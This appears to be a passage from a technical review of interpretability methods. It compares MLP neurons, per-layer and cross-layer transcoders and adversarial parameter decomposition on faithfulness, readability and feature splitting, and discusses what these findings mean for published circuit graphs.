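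After the correction, neurons did better than transcoders on KL divergence, which measures how far the replacement's next-token probabilities are from the original's. Transcoders still had a much lower FVU. The same pattern appeared in other models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

However, the comparison gives neurons an advantage because the linear maps were optimised partly for KL divergence, while transcoder training usually targets only the MLP's output. A fair test would give transcoders a similar correction trained on the same measure. The result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer retain enough information to predict the model's output well, but it is weaker evidence about which basis is better.

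Neurons were more readable than their reputation suggests. In one test, a language model saw ten excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably lower when they came from the whole range. Another test trained a classifier for each of the 113 yes-or-no tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, using only one unit per classifier. Neurons beat transcoder features on average in all eight models, by between 0.011 and 0.071 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

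### What transcoders add

Transcoders have their clearest advantage on very specific concepts. Gemma Scope often has a feature for a particular two-word phrase, while dense models almost never have a neuron for one. The result also depends on how the transcoder is trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the selected feature's strongest example contained the phrase 21.7% of the time with a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% with an ordinary TopK one, although the two performed about equally well as classifiers. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a model that splits its MLPs into many small experts, reached 20.1%. Having more neurons may therefore provide some of the detail that dense models need a transcoder for.

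Shabalin and Piotrowski also traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three important neurons in layer 22 respond to the word, but none means only "red". One also responds to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One of their TopK transcoders has two features that are active only on "red" and combine these neurons with a few others. The decoder of one is roughly

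$$0.68\,n_1 + 0.38\,n_2 + 0.15\,n_3 + 0.09\,n_4$$

where $n_1$ is the output direction of the neuron for "red" and "transparent", and $n_2$ that of the colour neuron. The combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for $n_1$ alone. Here the transcoder seems to separate meanings that the neurons mix. But the Gemma Scope transcoder has only neuron features in the corresponding graph, with the same mixture of meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure how far the model truly represents the cleaner features.

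The main results cover dense models without chat training, and mostly English text. There were no systematic human ratings of interpretability. The faithfulness tests use only Jacobians, which describe the response to a very small change. A feature with a poor Jacobian score could still correctly predict the effect of a larger change.

### Comparing transcoders with a decomposition of the weights

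Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) divides the model's own weights into simple pieces. It also keeps the model's nonlinearities in place, so its explanation has the same form as the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token.

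They replaced all four MLPs at once with VPD's pieces, with PLTs or with CLTs, and measured the increase in prediction loss. VPD raised the loss less at any given level of sparsity, whether they counted active units per weight matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to match each MLP's output, so the measure favored VPD.

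To remove this advantage, they trained new PLTs and CLTs on the final output as well. Each transcoder can receive either the input its MLP has in the original model or an input that already contains the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss when they tested each method with both kinds of input. The PLT figures for matching conditions are the best reported.

| Method | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with errors |
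|---|---|---|
| PLT, trained on original inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| PLT, trained on inputs with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer has a clear lead, and the best PLTs beat it under the conditions they were trained for. They fail badly under the other condition, and CLTs behave the same way. A faithful copy of an MLP should work about equally well under both, because the original MLP accepts any input. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying their own MLPs. This is strong evidence against training transcoders on the final output alone, but it applies less directly to published transcoders, which are mostly trained to match MLP outputs.

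A second comparison concerns feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces when given up to eight times as much capacity. PLTs and CLTs used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

VPD's training discourages splitting because the output has to stay about the same whichever unneeded pieces are removed. Suppose a mechanism writes 1 unit, and a decomposition splits it into three near-copies, each for different contexts. Only one copy would count as needed on any input, but if the other two stay on, the output contains 3 units and the loss rises.

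The researchers also matched the decoder directions of small and large dictionaries. Of the features in the smaller PLT, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because VPD's pieces generally differ a lot between runs, and a piece with no match can't have several. Between seeds, the closest pairs had an average similarity of about 0.5 for VPD and 0.81 for PLTs trained in the usual way. The constant number of pieces in use is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

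VPD also falls short of its own standard of faithfulness. When an adversary takes 20 optimisation steps to find the most harmful way to remove supposedly unneeded pieces, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.83. With 160 steps it is 25.3, and the model no longer works. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be undesirable, but this does not settle how robust a faithful decomposition should be. No one has yet compared VPD with transcoders on a model of the size used in most circuit research.

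### Consequences for published circuits

These problems don't affect all published graphs equally. The bias towards skipping removes intermediate steps but does not favour adding false ones. It therefore doesn't explain the Texas features in the graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the swap to California in the original model is independent evidence for them. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful. It could be a true memorised link or a two-step computation that the CLT shortened, and the California swap is not evidence for one over the other.

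Circuits from per-layer transcoders, such as those for planning in Qwen-3 models, can't skip an MLP in this way, but they can still contain features that memorise repeated text. The risk is greatest for prompts taken from well-known documents. Researchers can check for it by varying the wording slightly and seeing whether the model and the transcoder still agree.

Late nodes in these graphs often represent neurons, so they correspond to real units in the model even if their labels are wrong. Most early nodes don't. They may still be correct, but the evidence for them has to come from clamping experiments, and most published ones test whether a feature affects the output, not whether the model computes the feature as the graph shows.

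The CLTs behind the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs are private and much larger than the open ones, and none of the comparisons covers them. Olah tested Jacobian matching only on the absolute-value problem, so its effect on a language model's circuits is unknown. The most informative missing experiment would break the connection between two layers for a single signal, as in the XOR model, on a prompt where a CLT and a PLT disagree. The behaviour should persist if several layers only repeat the signal, but fail if a later layer depends on the earlier result, in which case the graph that left out the step would be wrong.
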